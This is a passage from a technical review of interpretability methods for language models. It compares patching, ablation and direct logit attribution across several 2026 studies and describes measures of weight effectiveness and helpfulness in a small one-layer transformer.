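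The model assumes that the output is linear in the components and that the other components stay fixed when one changes, which self-repair violates. Khemais tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five versions of the name task and found the same disagreement between patching and ablation in most of them, but it was weak or absent in at least one.

Comparing direct contributions between two inputs can be more useful than patching when the aim is to study how the inputs differ. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which a model has to infer a rule from examples. In one task, a question mark stands for an arithmetic operation, as in "8 ? 6 = 14". Changing one example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across all their tests. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer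 to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, it followed the changed example's rule 81% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues wanted to find the heads that fail to resolve this conflict. They argue that patching would give false positives. Copying an early head's activation from the prompt without the conflict improves the answer because later heads no longer receive conflicting information, but the early head may only have carried the conflict, and the failure may have occurred later. They therefore compared each head's direct contributions on the two prompts and scored each head by how much its preference for the correct rule over the odd one fell.

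Their argument applies to ordinary patching, where a change spreads through all later layers. Path patching could replace only a head's direct route to the output. If $C$ and $C'$ are the head's outputs on the two prompts, and $S$ stays fixed, the logit difference between tokens $t$ and $s$ would change by

$$\frac{(w_t - w_s) \cdot (C' - C)}{S},$$

which is the change in the head's direct contribution. So the two methods agree once they follow the same path.

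Jiao and colleagues then tested the heads by switching them off (ablation). In Qwen3-0.6B, switching off the five highest-scoring heads raised accuracy on the arithmetic prompts with a conflict by a relative 10.3%, while switching off five random heads lowered it slightly. The best gains in the other three models were between 1.9% and 4.3%. This supports the claim that the chosen heads do some harm, though the harm was small in most of the models.

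The high-scoring heads were mostly in late layers, which Jiao and colleagues take as evidence that models resolve conflicts late. However, the method can find only heads that affect the output directly. Ahmad and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier studies of self-repair. They say those studies found compensating components only in late layers because direct logit attribution gets worse further from the output.

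Van Breda and Acar (2026) report a much more negative result in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied a transformer that reads data points and writes a formula to fit them, and looked for the components that make it write a particular operation, such as a sine. Their search method, PATCHES, tests many combinations of components at once. One of the circuits it found for the sine had 57 components and passed all their tests. They compared PATCHES with a method they call direct logit attribution, which needed almost the whole model to pass the test of reproducing the model's behaviour.

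Van Breda and Acar tested a method that replaces one component's activation at a time, reruns the model and ranks the components by the change in the logit. This method doesn't sum direct contributions. They then started from a model with every component replaced and restored the components in ranked order. Restoring the first 50 didn't improve the score.

One likely reason is that components depend on each other. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that works only if two others both do. Replacing either of the two in an intact model breaks the behaviour, so both rank high. But if every component has been replaced, restoring one of the two has no effect until the other is also restored. The experiment is therefore good evidence against assembling circuits from effects measured one at a time, but it doesn't show whether selecting components by their direct contributions would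 have worked better.

### Large weights that never help

All the scores so far describe particular texts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows what can go wrong when we instead look for a model's important weights by reading them directly, or by averaging over enough text for them to stand out. The Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so the scale $S$ plays no part.

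The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". Three paths add to the logits: the direct path from the current token and its position, the attention heads, and the MLP layer. The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", the attention heads to "ely", and the MLP layer to "ATION", but the model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. Looking only at each component's top token would therefore miss the model's answer.

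On the direct path, the weight from one token to another is the dot product of the first token's embedding and the second token's output weights, so it is the same in every text. The largest weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Training would not favour such a weight if it could set every weight separately. But the vocabulary has about 16.8 million pairs of tokens, and their direct weights all come from about 2.1 million parameters, so improving one weight changes others. Turner and colleagues call a weight an interference weight if it connects two interpretable parts of the model in this way and is either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

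Averaging contributions over text doesn't solve the problem. The direct contribution of "IN" to "utions" is the same large number every time "IN" occurs, so "utions" stays at the top of the list however much text we use. The average has to account for whether the contribution affects the prediction.

Turner and colleagues measure this with what they call effectiveness. Let $a$ be the vector of contributions that a weight makes to all the logits, and $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token. The effectiveness is

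$$\tfrac{1}{2} \, \mathbb{E}\big[ \text{Var}_p(a) \big],$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability, and the average runs over the training text. It estimates how far the probabilities would move without the weight. Adding the same amount to every logit has zero variance, as it should. If a weight adds $a_t$ to one token's logit and nothing to the rest, the variance is $a_t^2 \, p_t (1 - p_t)$:

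| Contribution to one token | Token's probability | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.42 |

The smaller contribution scores over 300 times higher because it acts on a token that the model might actually predict. In the trained model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

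Effectiveness has no sign, so it can't show whether a weight helps or harms the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues therefore remove the weight and measure the average change in the loss, which they call helpfulness. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. One hidden feature that responds to the ends of French words had its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down the list but left some harmful weights near the top. Sometimes the largest weights do help, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were on pieces of Chinese characters.

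They also tested the ranking by deleting weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, starting with the least effective. Deleting 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01. Choosing which weights to delete by size alone raised it far more.

Anthropic's earlier circuit-tracing work proposed averages that take less computation for the weights between features in larger models. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies each weight by a measure of how the two features are active together over a body of text, and a variant called TWERA also accounts for the receiving feature's activation. A large weight between two features that are never active together gets a score of zero. The researchers found many such weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized language model.

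ERA and TWERA assume that a large effect on a later feature will also affect the output. Effectiveness tests this assumption directly, but Turner and colleagues report that the rankings are quite similar and that neither effectiveness nor helpfulness scales well to the largest models. Even in their tiny model, they needed up to a billion tokens of text to estimate whether a weight helps on average, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others.
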